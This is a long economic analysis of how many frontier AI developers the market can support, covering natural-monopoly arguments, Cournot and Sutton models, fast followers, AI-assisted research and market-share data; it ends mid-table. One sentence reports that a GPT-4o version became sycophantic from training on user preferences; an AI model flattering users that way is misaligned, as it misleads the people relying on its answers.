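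Chipmaking is a precedent for consolidation under rising costs. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, and in 2020 only three could make 7-nanometre ones. That is a net loss of 11% a year over about 18 years. The same rate would leave between five and six of today's eight frontier AI developers in January 2030. tmychow chose chipmaking because it had consolidated, so 11% is probably nearer the top of the range for capital-heavy industries than the middle.

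tmychow's argument is weaker on niches. Firms that trade with their own money have formed a stable oligopoly, each with its own speciality, because they guard their methods and bind departing staff with non-compete agreements. California prohibits such agreements, so AI developers' secrets spread to rivals when staff leave. tmychow also found that the typical model stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter for only three weeks, and took this as a sign that buyers switch to whatever performs best. But a developer can displace its own model by releasing a better one, so the same few companies could supply the most used models for years even if the models change quickly.

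tmychow expected even fewer survivors among consumer chatbots, reasoning that people would tend to pick one and stay with it, as they do with search engines. ChatGPT was well ahead at the time. Pejic reports that ChatGPT's lead among consumers is now shrinking sharply, which counts against the comparison with search, or at least against the idea that OpenAI had already won.

Many investors have backed several labs at once. Sequoia Capital put money into OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and three others, and Andreessen Horowitz backed OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. An investor might do this because it expects many labs to prosper or because it has no idea which one will, and tmychow suspected that the second reason was the usual one.

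Investing in many companies works well for ordinary start-ups because early shares are cheap. If an investor puts equal sums into seven labs and six fail, the seventh must return seven times its stake for the investor to break even. A lab that already needs billions of dollars is less likely to do that. But an investor who bought into the eventual winner early enough could still make a large profit, so tmychow's description of diversification as "indecisive" is a little harsh.

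These forecasts depend on scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers use more compute. If improvement stopped, tmychow thought free open models would catch up and most of the profit would go to products built on them. If it slowed, labs might specialise in different areas of research, and several could survive. The forecast that only a few labs survive and most of the investments become worthless requires scaling to continue.

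### Two races with different runners

Pejic considers who can keep paying for better models and sees a race between Anthropic and Google. Parekh's scoreboard, from about a week earlier, compares the capabilities of public models and shows a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's shares rose on their first day, slumped and then recovered, much as other technology shares have after listing. Pejic argues that only a wild rally would have shown investors were ready for a second and riskier AI listing. OpenAI, whose operating loss in the last quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, might therefore have to accept a valuation well below the $1.25 trillion it last sought from private investors. Google doesn't have this problem, because it has other income and owns its chips, data centres and distribution.

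Pejic writes that cash often translates "linearly" into better models, but gives too little support for this claim. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of its compute. Some of the evidence for Anthropic's strength, the figure of 55% for its share of what businesses spend on direct access to models, comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in the company.

OpenAI could refute the argument fairly quickly by going public at a valuation of $1.25 trillion or more. A poor listing would not be enough to confirm it, since OpenAI could raise less money than it wanted and still train one of the best models. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, makes a more general forecast about money running short, warning that dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

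### Interests and tests

Amodei has the most direct interest in being believed, because a market with three or four suppliers offers investors lasting profits without looking like a monopoly. The prediction may still be right. Gil also counted three or four clear winners, and this is a little more persuasive because Gil's investments include Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and would probably pay more for models if it had fewer suppliers.

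Gartner and AlixPartners both have something to sell to companies that fear consolidation, and neither could easily base a sales pitch on stability. Gartner's *Create a Defensible Position in the $4.7T AI Market* warns that the number of AI vendors will shrink, asks readers which side they will be on and offers a guide to winning. AlixPartners earns fees from companies in trouble.

Only the 75% forecast has both a number and a year, but Pangeanic gives no starting total, so nobody could check it without Gartner's list. Gil's forecast of who would lead can be checked in mid-2027. Amodei's forecast has no date, but it describes a market in which training budgets are no longer growing so fast. Amodei also expects AI to earn trillions of dollars before 2030, so the start of 2030 would be a fair time to check. The forecast would be wrong if only one or two developers, or five or more, had been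 within three months of the best model for the previous year.

### Four markets instead of one number

Maximilian Gahntz, an adviser to the Economic Democracy Fund and senior fellow at Mozilla, treats the structure of the AI market as still undecided in *Who Wins AI?* (2026). Gahntz asks how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one, then combines two possible answers to each question into four possible markets.

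In *Generic AI*, training and serving costs fall sharply and more companies reach the frontier, as happens with medicines once their patents expire. In *Brent Crude AI*, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In *Specialized Frontiers*, general models are largely interchangeable, but developers with the right data hold lasting leads in particular fields. In *Big AI*, scaling continues, and each generation of models needs more compute, data and capital than the last, so only companies with access to enormous sums can take part.

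The numbers and signs below are rough inferences from Gahntz's two questions. They use a limit of about three months behind the best model.

| Market | Models | Capital needed | Developers near the frontier | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | More than ten | Newcomers match the leaders on small budgets; prices fall close to the cost of serving |
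| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Three to five | Buyers switch over small price differences, but only the richest companies release top models |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different in each field | Low | Many, each leading in one field | Separate developers stay ahead for years in areas such as law, medicine or engineering |
| Big AI | Different | High | Two to four | The same companies keep the lead and their profit margins while training costs rise |

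Amodei's forecast fits *Big AI*, in which entry costs are high and products differ. Gil's and Pejic's forecasts also depend on high capital costs, as does tmychow's if scaling continues. The forecasts of a small number of developers could therefore all be wrong if building a good model turns out to be cheap. The forecasters agree less on whether models are interchangeable.

In *The Commanding Heights*, Will Manidis and Roberts (2026), by contrast, expect each new frontier model to become a commodity within months, and lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the points that AI must pass through to be useful. They cite as precedents Gutenberg, who went insolvent, and the people who made railway fortunes without ever building a locomotive. Their forecast is about who profits, and it fits both *Brent Crude AI* and *Generic AI*, because models can be interchangeable even if only three companies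 make them.

The evidence on specialised models is similarly mixed. Gartner expects spending on them to grow 210% in 2026, twice the rate for general models, which seems to favour *Specialized Frontiers*. In dollars, though, spending would rise by about $11.9 billion for general models and $3.3 billion for specialised ones. Growth from a small base is weak evidence of whether any developer can hold a lead in its field.

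The market also looks different depending on how far developers are behind the leader. At the front, it looks like *Big AI*, with three companies that spend heavily and sell recognisably different products. Six months behind, it looks much more like *Generic AI*, with cheaper models from Moonshot, Z.ai and others that buyers can swap fairly easily. Both markets could persist for years if the leaders keep advancing, and a developer could then fall from the first into the second without closing.

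Gahntz concludes that only *Big AI* would justify the frontier labs' present valuations, whereas suppliers of chips and computing power would do well in all four possible markets. A company such as Google, which trains models and also makes chips and rents out data centres, can withstand misjudging which market will develop. Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly rent their hardware, depend much more on one of the four.

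## Economic theory of how many developers can survive

Amodei, Gil and Pejic all expect few frontier developers because the best models cost so much to build. High costs alone don't determine the number, since airlines and power stations are also expensive and many companies run them. In economic theory, the number of developers the market can support depends mostly on whether the market grows faster than the cost of training, and on how much more customers will pay for the best model than for one a few months behind it.

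### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street adds to the cost without delivering more water. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made a similar case, separately and together. Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise that case and try to refute it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

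The argument starts with fixed and marginal costs. A developer trains a model once and can then use it to answer any number of questions, so the average cost of an answer falls as usage grows. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. The same model can plan holidays and find errors in software, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

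Economists test for a natural monopoly by asking whether costs are subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing Q answers, one firm is cheaper than two when

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose each firm pays a fixed cost F for training and a marginal cost c for each answer. Two firms that supply Q1 and Q2 answers pay 2F + c(Q1 + Q2) in total. One firm supplying all of those answers would pay F + c(Q1 + Q2), which is always F less.

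Almost any software passes this test, so the size of the saving matters more than whether a product passes. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's costs at roughly $1 billion for training and $5 billion for answering questions. Splitting the customers between two such firms would raise the total from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. If research and serving cost the same, as they roughly did in OpenAI's 2025 spending on computing, the split would raise the total by 50%.

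Goldstein and Salib object that high fixed costs are not enough to keep out competitors. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. The objection is fair for data centres but weaker for models, because a developer can copy a finished model onto new chips without training it again.

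Marginal costs are low compared with training costs but far from zero. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, contrast AI with web browsers, which cost almost nothing to supply to one more user. They think the cost of each use favours companies that own more of the supply chain or can subsidise AI from another business. So a higher marginal cost makes it less important to spread the cost of a training run over many users, but it also gives Google an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

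The argument's next premise is that early entrants have taken the scarce inputs: chips, skilled researchers and good data. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds that these shortages reinforce each other. Researchers want to work where the computing power is, so a newcomer often has to hire people from the leaders and pay them extra to move. This makes entry more expensive, but a rich enough newcomer can still afford it.

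The last premise concerns user data. Narechania argued that the first firm on the market collects data from its customers before any competitor can, uses it to improve its product, and so attracts more customers. Vipra and Korinek already considered this effect minor in 2023. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help the firm that is behind if each extra batch improves a model much less than the one before. A developer with a thousand users then gains more from the next thousand than a developer with a hundred million does.

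*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a longer list of conditions: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. Frontier AI clearly has economies of scale and scope, but its network effects look weak. Its costs are partly sunk, meaning that a developer leaving the market could not recover all of them. An outdated model is worth little, but a developer can rent out spare chips, as SpaceX has done.

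Homogeneity is the hardest condition to meet, because Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini differ in ways that some customers care about. Chan and colleagues note that consumers use several AI products side by side, whereas they mostly used one browser. A single developer might therefore serve many customers worse, even if it could serve everyone at a lower cost.

Vipra and Korinek expected a concentrated market for the most advanced models and intense competition among less advanced ones. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4 and called the competition fierce. They still thought rising investment was shrinking the number of developers a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it or investment would grow faster.

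### How many developers can cover their costs

Subadditivity identifies the cheapest arrangement, but companies may not end up with it. To estimate how many firms would stay in the market, economists often use Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which each firm chooses how much to sell.

1. The price falls as total sales Q rise: P = a − bQ. Each unit costs c to supply.
2. Each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, taking the others' quantities as given. With n identical firms, each sells (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).
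3. The price then exceeds marginal cost by (a − c) / (n + 1).
4. Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs: S / (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² / b measures the size of the market.

A firm stays if this profit covers its fixed cost F, and new firms enter until another firm could not cover F. The number of firms is therefore √(S/F) − 1, rounded down to a whole number.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms | Each earns before F | Each would earn with one more firm |
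|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 11.1 |
| 800 | 32 | 4 | 32 | 22.2 |
| 800 | 64 | 2 | 88.9 | 50 |

If the market and the fixed cost both double, the number of firms that can survive stays the same. If the market doubles while the fixed cost quadruples, half the firms must exit. The number of developers therefore depends on how fast sales grow relative to training costs.

A small difference between the growth rates of market size and fixed cost quickly changes how many firms a market has room for. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about threefold a year. If the fixed cost grows at that rate and market size grows fourfold a year, a market with room for exactly four firms will have room for six after three years. If the two growth rates are reversed, it will have room for only two.

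The formula also suggests that fixed costs alone would not easily produce a monopoly. A monopolist would earn S/4 before fixed costs, and a second firm can survive unless F is above S/9. Training would therefore have to cost more than 44% of a monopolist's earnings before fixed costs to leave only one firm. Amodei's forecast of three or four suppliers is easier to derive from the formula than a single winner.

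The model assumes that firms are identical and compete over quantities, which describes AI poorly. If firms sold the same product and competed on price, each would undercut the others until the price equalled marginal cost, and none could recover the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to it in late 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running AI models. Only one firm eventually survives under pure Bertrand competition, but differences between products soften price competition and leave room for more.

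The model also leaves out investors and parent companies. Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue, and shareholders may fund losses for years because they expect a larger market later. More developers can then survive than current sales would support. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all grew as the market expanded. The researchers warned that this coexistence might fade once growth slowed and capital became scarcer.

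### When firms choose how much to spend

Cournot's model takes the fixed cost as given, but frontier developers choose theirs. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, built a theory around that choice in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Every firm in an industry must pay some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, and Sutton called these exogenous. Advertising and research are endogenous sunk costs, because each firm decides how much to spend on making customers prefer its product.

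A larger market has room for more firms if sunk costs are exogenous, but it may not if they are endogenous. When a market doubles in size, taking customers from a rival becomes twice as valuable, so every firm has a reason to spend more on quality, and a firm that doesn't keep up loses its customers. This extra spending can keep the larger market from supporting any more firms than before.

In the Cournot formula, suppose competition pushes each firm to spend a fixed share k of the market's size S, so that F = kS. A firm in a market of n firms then stays if 1 / (n + 1)² is at least k, whatever the value of S. The market has room for four firms at k = 4% and for two at k = 8%.

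Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, but even the largest markets stayed concentrated in heavily advertised industries, such as frozen food.

Frontier AI seems to fit the theory well, since developers spend on training mainly to outperform their rivals. If each increase in revenue goes to larger training runs, a market worth trillions of dollars might support no more frontier developers than today's does, so growth alone might not prevent consolidation.

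How high k goes depends on how much quality a developer can buy with more money. In most industries, each extra million improves the product less than the last, so outspending a rival eventually isn't worth it. *Who will provide AI to the world?*, a newsletter essay, makes this point about concentration in general, but adds that the gains from training larger AI models did not seem to be slowing.

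The number of developers that can survive also depends on how widely an improvement applies. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton described the flow meter industry, where many firms survive despite heavy research spending because a better meter of one type is little use to a buyer who needs another. General AI models have so far been different, because one training run can improve a model at programming, law and medicine together, so a developer that outspends the rest can win customers in all three. Gahntz's *Specialized Frontiers* depends on training runs no longer bringing such broad gains.

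### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive in absolute terms, but argue that it costs too little relative to demand to keep rivals out of the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, whereas serving ChatGPT's users cost about $5 billion and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

The reasoning is sound and matches the role of S/F in the Cournot formula, but the figures are out of date. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. If research still takes half of that, the fixed cost is about 25 times what Goldstein and Salib assumed, partly because they counted only the final training run.

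On the same split, OpenAI's serving costs would have been about $6 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue was $10 billion, which would have left about $4 billion to cover $6 billion of research computing, before staff costs. Anthropic did better, with $17 billion of revenue and a total computing bill of nearly $10 billion, but still made an operating loss. Neither company's fixed costs are small compared with what it earns from customers.

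Goldstein and Salib would probably answer that these losses come from investment in future models. That is partly right, because a developer trains today for next year's market. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, which implies that its sales grew by more than half in three months. At that pace, sales would grow almost sixfold in a year, twice the usual growth in training spending. But Anthropic may have taken some of those sales from rivals, and one quarter is a short time to extrapolate from.

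Goldstein and Salib's second argument is about fast followers, developers that match the leaders some months later at much lower cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They suggest that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the 19th century, a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply and undercut the first. Performance also follows a power law, so each further improvement requires much more compute. Goldstein and Salib cite 2020 estimates by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in which ten times as much compute cuts a language model's prediction error by only about 11%. A developer that accepts a slightly worse model can therefore save most of the training cost.

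Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which cost just over $5 million to train and clearly outperformed GPT-4. Critics replied that the $5 million left out the cost of the research behind the final run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

The example is less impressive because V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4. If costs halve every eight months, $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek still beat the trend. Over six months, the delay that Goldstein and Salib emphasise, the trend cuts costs by only about 40%. A follower that close to the leaders needs to save in other ways, such as by accepting lower quality, designing its model better or learning from the leaders' models.

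Learning from the leaders has limits. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that small models trained on the answers of large ones could approach the large models' abilities. Vipra and Korinek cite later research finding that such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the originals' breadth and depth. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many details of their models. Still, Kimi K2.5 shows that large savings are possible, at least when the model being matched is as inefficient as Grok 4.

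Goldstein and Salib's third argument is that user data has lost much of its value. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who can design good problems and virtual environments, and user data is nearly irrelevant to that work. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib allow for exceptions, such as a model learning an electrician's job, which might need to guide people through real repairs.

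This answers the user-data premise fairly well but strengthens the premise about fixed costs. A newcomer that no longer needs 100 million users may need a larger budget, because building environments and running a model through millions of attempts both cost money. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that replacing collected data with simulation or synthetic data makes computing power a bigger barrier.

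Goldstein and Salib also argue that fierce competition makes monopoly unlikely. They imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each take in $10 trillion a year and charge little more than the cost of running their models, leaving each with a profit of about 1%, or $100 billion. If that profit also had to pay for training, it would probably fall short. Korinek and Vipra thought simple extrapolation pointed to models costing $1 trillion to train by 2030, ten times that profit.

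Tough price competition can therefore leave fewer developers, because each needs a larger share of the market to cover the same fixed cost. Fast followers help customers by limiting how much a leader can charge and for how long, but they also reduce the profits that pay for the next frontier model, and the weakest leader will be affected first. Goldstein and Salib partly accept this point when they argue, following the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, that some market power encourages innovation. They count roughly four firms at the frontier and consider that number close to ideal, so they disagree with Amodei less than their title suggests.

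### Whether customers accept the second best

Fast following can prevent consolidation among frontier developers only if followers earn enough to keep up, which depends on whether customers will pay for a model that is several months behind.

Silicon Continent argues that open-weight models put a ceiling on frontier prices. It compares MiniMax M2.5, which costs $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models produce), with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. Customers evidently don't see the two as interchangeable, since Anthropic's revenue has kept rising even though its model costs 22 times as much. This suggests that open-weight models do limit frontier prices, but only at a high level.

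The number of developers that can survive probably differs by task. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global AI market to split into two tiers*, the research firm Bernstein expects consumer uses such as ordering drinks and booking hotels to become commodities fairly quickly. Once a model is good enough for such a task, customers choose by price and availability. Bernstein expects coding, financial modelling and advanced scientific research to keep needing frontier models.

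Small differences in model quality can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while a model at 98% finishes only 13%. The power law makes the 98% model much cheaper to train, but a customer who needs finished work may still prefer the 99% model. As people give AI longer jobs, small differences in quality could be worth more, which would help the leaders.

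The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives the best evidence against consolidation. It counts the developers that offer the best available quality at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and most models kept their place for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But a developer can qualify with a cheap model of modest quality, so the count doesn't show how many developers are near the top. The OECD also calls the market highly oligopolistic.

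Followers do not yet seem to be close substitutes for the leaders, since China's leading AI firms earn much less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Export rules, trust and low prices account for some of that gap, so it doesn't reflect quality alone. Still, a typical follower has far less sales revenue to spend on catching up. Fast following seems likely to keep many developers in business six months or more behind the leaders, but not to add many within three months of them.

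### AI that does AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe another possible cause of consolidation that railways and water companies never had. If a developer's models help to build their successors, the developer with the best model improves fastest. They call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could keep widening the leader's advantage, provided that progress doesn't become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might give its owner a monopoly. The OECD now includes self-improving AI among the market features that threaten competition.

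However, feedback alone would not increase the number of months by which a follower trails the leader. If two developers had equal money and chips, and each improved at a speed that depended only on how good its current model was, the follower would reach every level of ability the same number of months after the leader. The difference in their abilities would still grow as progress sped up, because the leader would improve more during each month of the delay.

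METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, the best model from a developer six months behind would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, that model's horizon would be about 15 hours.

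A leader with something that followers can't get can increase its lead in months as well as in ability. It may use its best model internally for a while before selling it, or never sell it. It also pays less for research help from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, but a start-up without a good model has to pay a competitor's price.

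Other effects help followers. They can use any released frontier model, which may reduce their need for scarce experts, as Patel implied when objecting to Amodei.

Whether this is happening yet depends on the measure. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in the overall pace of its progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

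These results are compatible because they measure different things. METR measured what models can do on set tasks, OpenAI measured how much real research work they finish, and Google DeepMind measured whether the company advanced faster as a result. Even if OpenAI's tasks were typical of all its research and AI did its 46% instantly, the other 54% would take as long as before, so the research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. Waiting for chips to run experiments would reduce the gain further.

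Google DeepMind's finding is the most relevant to consolidation, because a leader can pull away only if its research speeds up, but it may already be out of date. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said using AI to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The finding and his account could both be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

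Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have strong models that can help with research, so any acceleration would probably reach all three. The developers behind them are at risk because customers could stop accepting their models even if they stayed the same number of months behind. One of the top three would leave the other two behind only if its lead, measured in months, grew from one release to the next. GPT-4 led for a year, but no lead since then has lasted much more than three months.

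## The market record since 2023

Since 2023, deals between companies have removed at most one real frontier competitor, while several developers have entered the field or returned to it. Consumers spread their visits over more chatbots than in mid-2025, but most business spending on models now goes to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From one leader to several

In September 2023, GPT-4 was so far ahead that Vipra and Korinek described a market with a single leader. INET's *Neural Network Effects* (2024) reported that 14 companies had a model better than the original GPT-4 in October 2024. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 a month later.

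Most of those companies weren't level with OpenAI, because the original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then. Korinek and Vipra used the LMSYS leaderboard, now called Arena, on which people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. If one model scores Δ points more than another, it should win a comparison with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The original GPT-4 scored 1186 and OpenAI's best model scored 1340, so the newer model would have won about 71% of comparisons between the two. A developer whose model had only just passed GPT-4 counted among the 16, but that model would still have lost about 70% of comparisons with the leader.

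Beating GPT-4 is now even weaker evidence that a developer is at the frontier. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and the mid-2026 leader 174, a gap more than six times the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and many of them could probably beat GPT-4 and still be far from the frontier.

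Distance from the current best model is a better test, and Stanford HAI (2026) gives Arena scores for March 2026 that allow a rough comparison:

| | November 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | OpenAI, 1340 | Anthropic, 1503 |
| Second | Google, 1303 | xAI, 1495 |
| Third | xAI, 1290 | Google, 1494 |
| Fourth | Anthropic, 1286 | OpenAI, 1481 |
| Developers within 25 points of the best | 1 | 4 |

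The same four companies were on top both times, but in March 2026 the fourth was only 22 points behind the first, which gives the leader a 53% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind the leader. At least six developers were therefore within 79 points, compared with at least five in 2024, when Meta was 73 points behind and three Chinese labs were also close. The gap among the top four narrowed a lot, but the number of developers close to the leader may not have grown.

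Comparing only two dates can mislead. The top four on Arena were about 97 points apart at one stage in 2025, wider than at either date in the table, according to *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), an essay on the structure of the AI industry. Arena also measures which answers people like, and followers do worse on harder tests. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, but it put the lag in hacking skill at six to seven months.

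### Entries, exits and deals

The last column of this table uses a cutoff of about six months behind the best model, and its earlier entries are partly a matter of judgement.

| Date | Event | Type | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk founds xAI | Entry | Plus one by August 2024 |
| March 2024 | Microsoft licenses Inflection's models and hires most of its staff | Licence-and-hire | Probably minus one |
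| June 2024 | Amazon licenses Adept's technology and hires much of its team | Licence-and-hire | None |
| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founds Safe Superintelligence | New lab | None so far |
| August 2024 | Google licenses Character.AI's models and hires its founders | Licence-and-hire | None |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Entry | Plus one, for a time |
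| February 2025 | Mira Murati, also from OpenAI, launches Thinking Machines | New lab | None so far |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 disappoints | Falling behind | Minus one, for about a year |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Purchase | None |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark | Return | Plus one |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Entry | Plus one, at least on general tests |
| 2026 | SpaceX buys Cursor, a coding tool | Purchase | None |

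Inflection is the only company in the table that was probably a frontier competitor and stopped being one because of a deal. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, which had only just lost first place. Within weeks, most of its staff were leaving for Microsoft. Inflection might have fallen behind without the deal. Microsoft did not take its place, since Microsoft is not among the eight developers that pass the compute test today.

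Adept built software agents and Character.AI built chatbots with personalities, and neither had a model close to the best. A licence-and-hire deal can still strengthen a leading developer without removing a rival. After the Character.AI deal, Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders, returned to Google to help lead work on Gemini.

SpaceX's purchases of xAI and Cursor also left the number of frontier developers unchanged. xAI kept building Grok under the same owner, and Cursor was mainly a customer of the frontier developers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) explained in *2025*, an annual report on business use of AI, that Cursor had grown partly by letting programmers use new models from any developer on the day they came out. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, so the sale matters to rival developers that sold models through Cursor.

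For years, model developers have rarely bought one another. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) covers acquisitions by AI companies from 2015 to 2025. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made 88 of them, and other companies that make chips, rent out computing or build models made 102. Most buyers wanted a company at another stage of the supply chain, usually one that makes applications. The 2026 deals look similar. They include SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and OpenAI's plan in May to buy Tomoro, whose roughly 150 engineers install AI systems inside companies. None of the 2026 purchases in the table joined two developers of general-purpose models.

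Developers have much more often left the frontier by falling behind. At least nine of the 16 that had passed GPT-4 by November 2024 are now outside the six-month limit, though some were probably never inside it. Meta's case shows that this kind of exit can be reversed. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both Meta and Musk's company as resurgent in August, but a fund manager it quoted did not think either had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee agreed that Meta was still behind.

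New companies have had a harder time since 2024. xAI was third on the LMSYS leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, and Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing in 30 months. Thinking Machines has released two models, which scored 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, according to FutureSearch (2026), when the top five scored between 54 and 58. An open-weight model from Xiaomi, a phone maker, scored 46. Money and former OpenAI staff have not been enough to bring the labs that started in 2024 and 2025 to the frontier, as they were for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI by 2021.

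### Chatbot users are spreading out

ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026. Gemini's rose from 8.9% to 27.3%, and Claude's from 1.6% to 8.9%. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, posted these figures on 11 June, according to PPC Land (2026). The text of the OECD's July brief does not contain them, though they are sometimes attributed to the OECD, perhaps because 防冷涂的腊 printed them right after numbers from that brief.

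The three shares give these values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

- June 2025: 76.4² + 8.9² + 1.6² ≈ 5,919
- May 2026: 52.7² + 27.3² + 8.9² ≈ 3,602

Adding the other four chatbots that Similarweb names (DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity) barely changes the totals, to 5,962 and 3,631, because small shares add little once squared. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which rose from 1.7 to 2.8. That is a large change for one year, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which apply that label to any market above 1,800.

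Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT's visits as roughly flat while the market grew. With flat visits, the fall in its share from 76.4% to 52.7% implies that total visits rose by about 45%. Gemini gained the most from this growth, helped by Google's control of Android and its search engine. The decline in ChatGPT's share may have stopped. In July, according to a BNP Paribas note on Webull, ChatGPT regained some share and Gemini slipped from 30.3% to 28.8%.

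Website visits leave out phone apps, use through other companies' software and the AI answers in Google's search results. Other sources agree on the direction but differ on the details. Fortune (2026) reported app data from Apptopia in which ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok had less than 4% of website visits at about the same time. *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (Tech Newsday, 2026) cited data from another firm, Sensor Tower, that put ChatGPT at 46.4% of users in May, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. It seems safe to conclude that consumer use has become less concentrated, but not to rely on any exact share, especially Grok's.

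### Business spending is concentrating

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the latest edition of the report on business AI, shows the opposite trend. It estimates how companies divide their spending on direct access to language models, which they mostly use to build the models into their own software.

| Measure | Date | Three largest shares listed | HHI from those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot website visits | June 2025 | ChatGPT 76.4%, Gemini 8.9%, Claude 1.6% | 5,919 |
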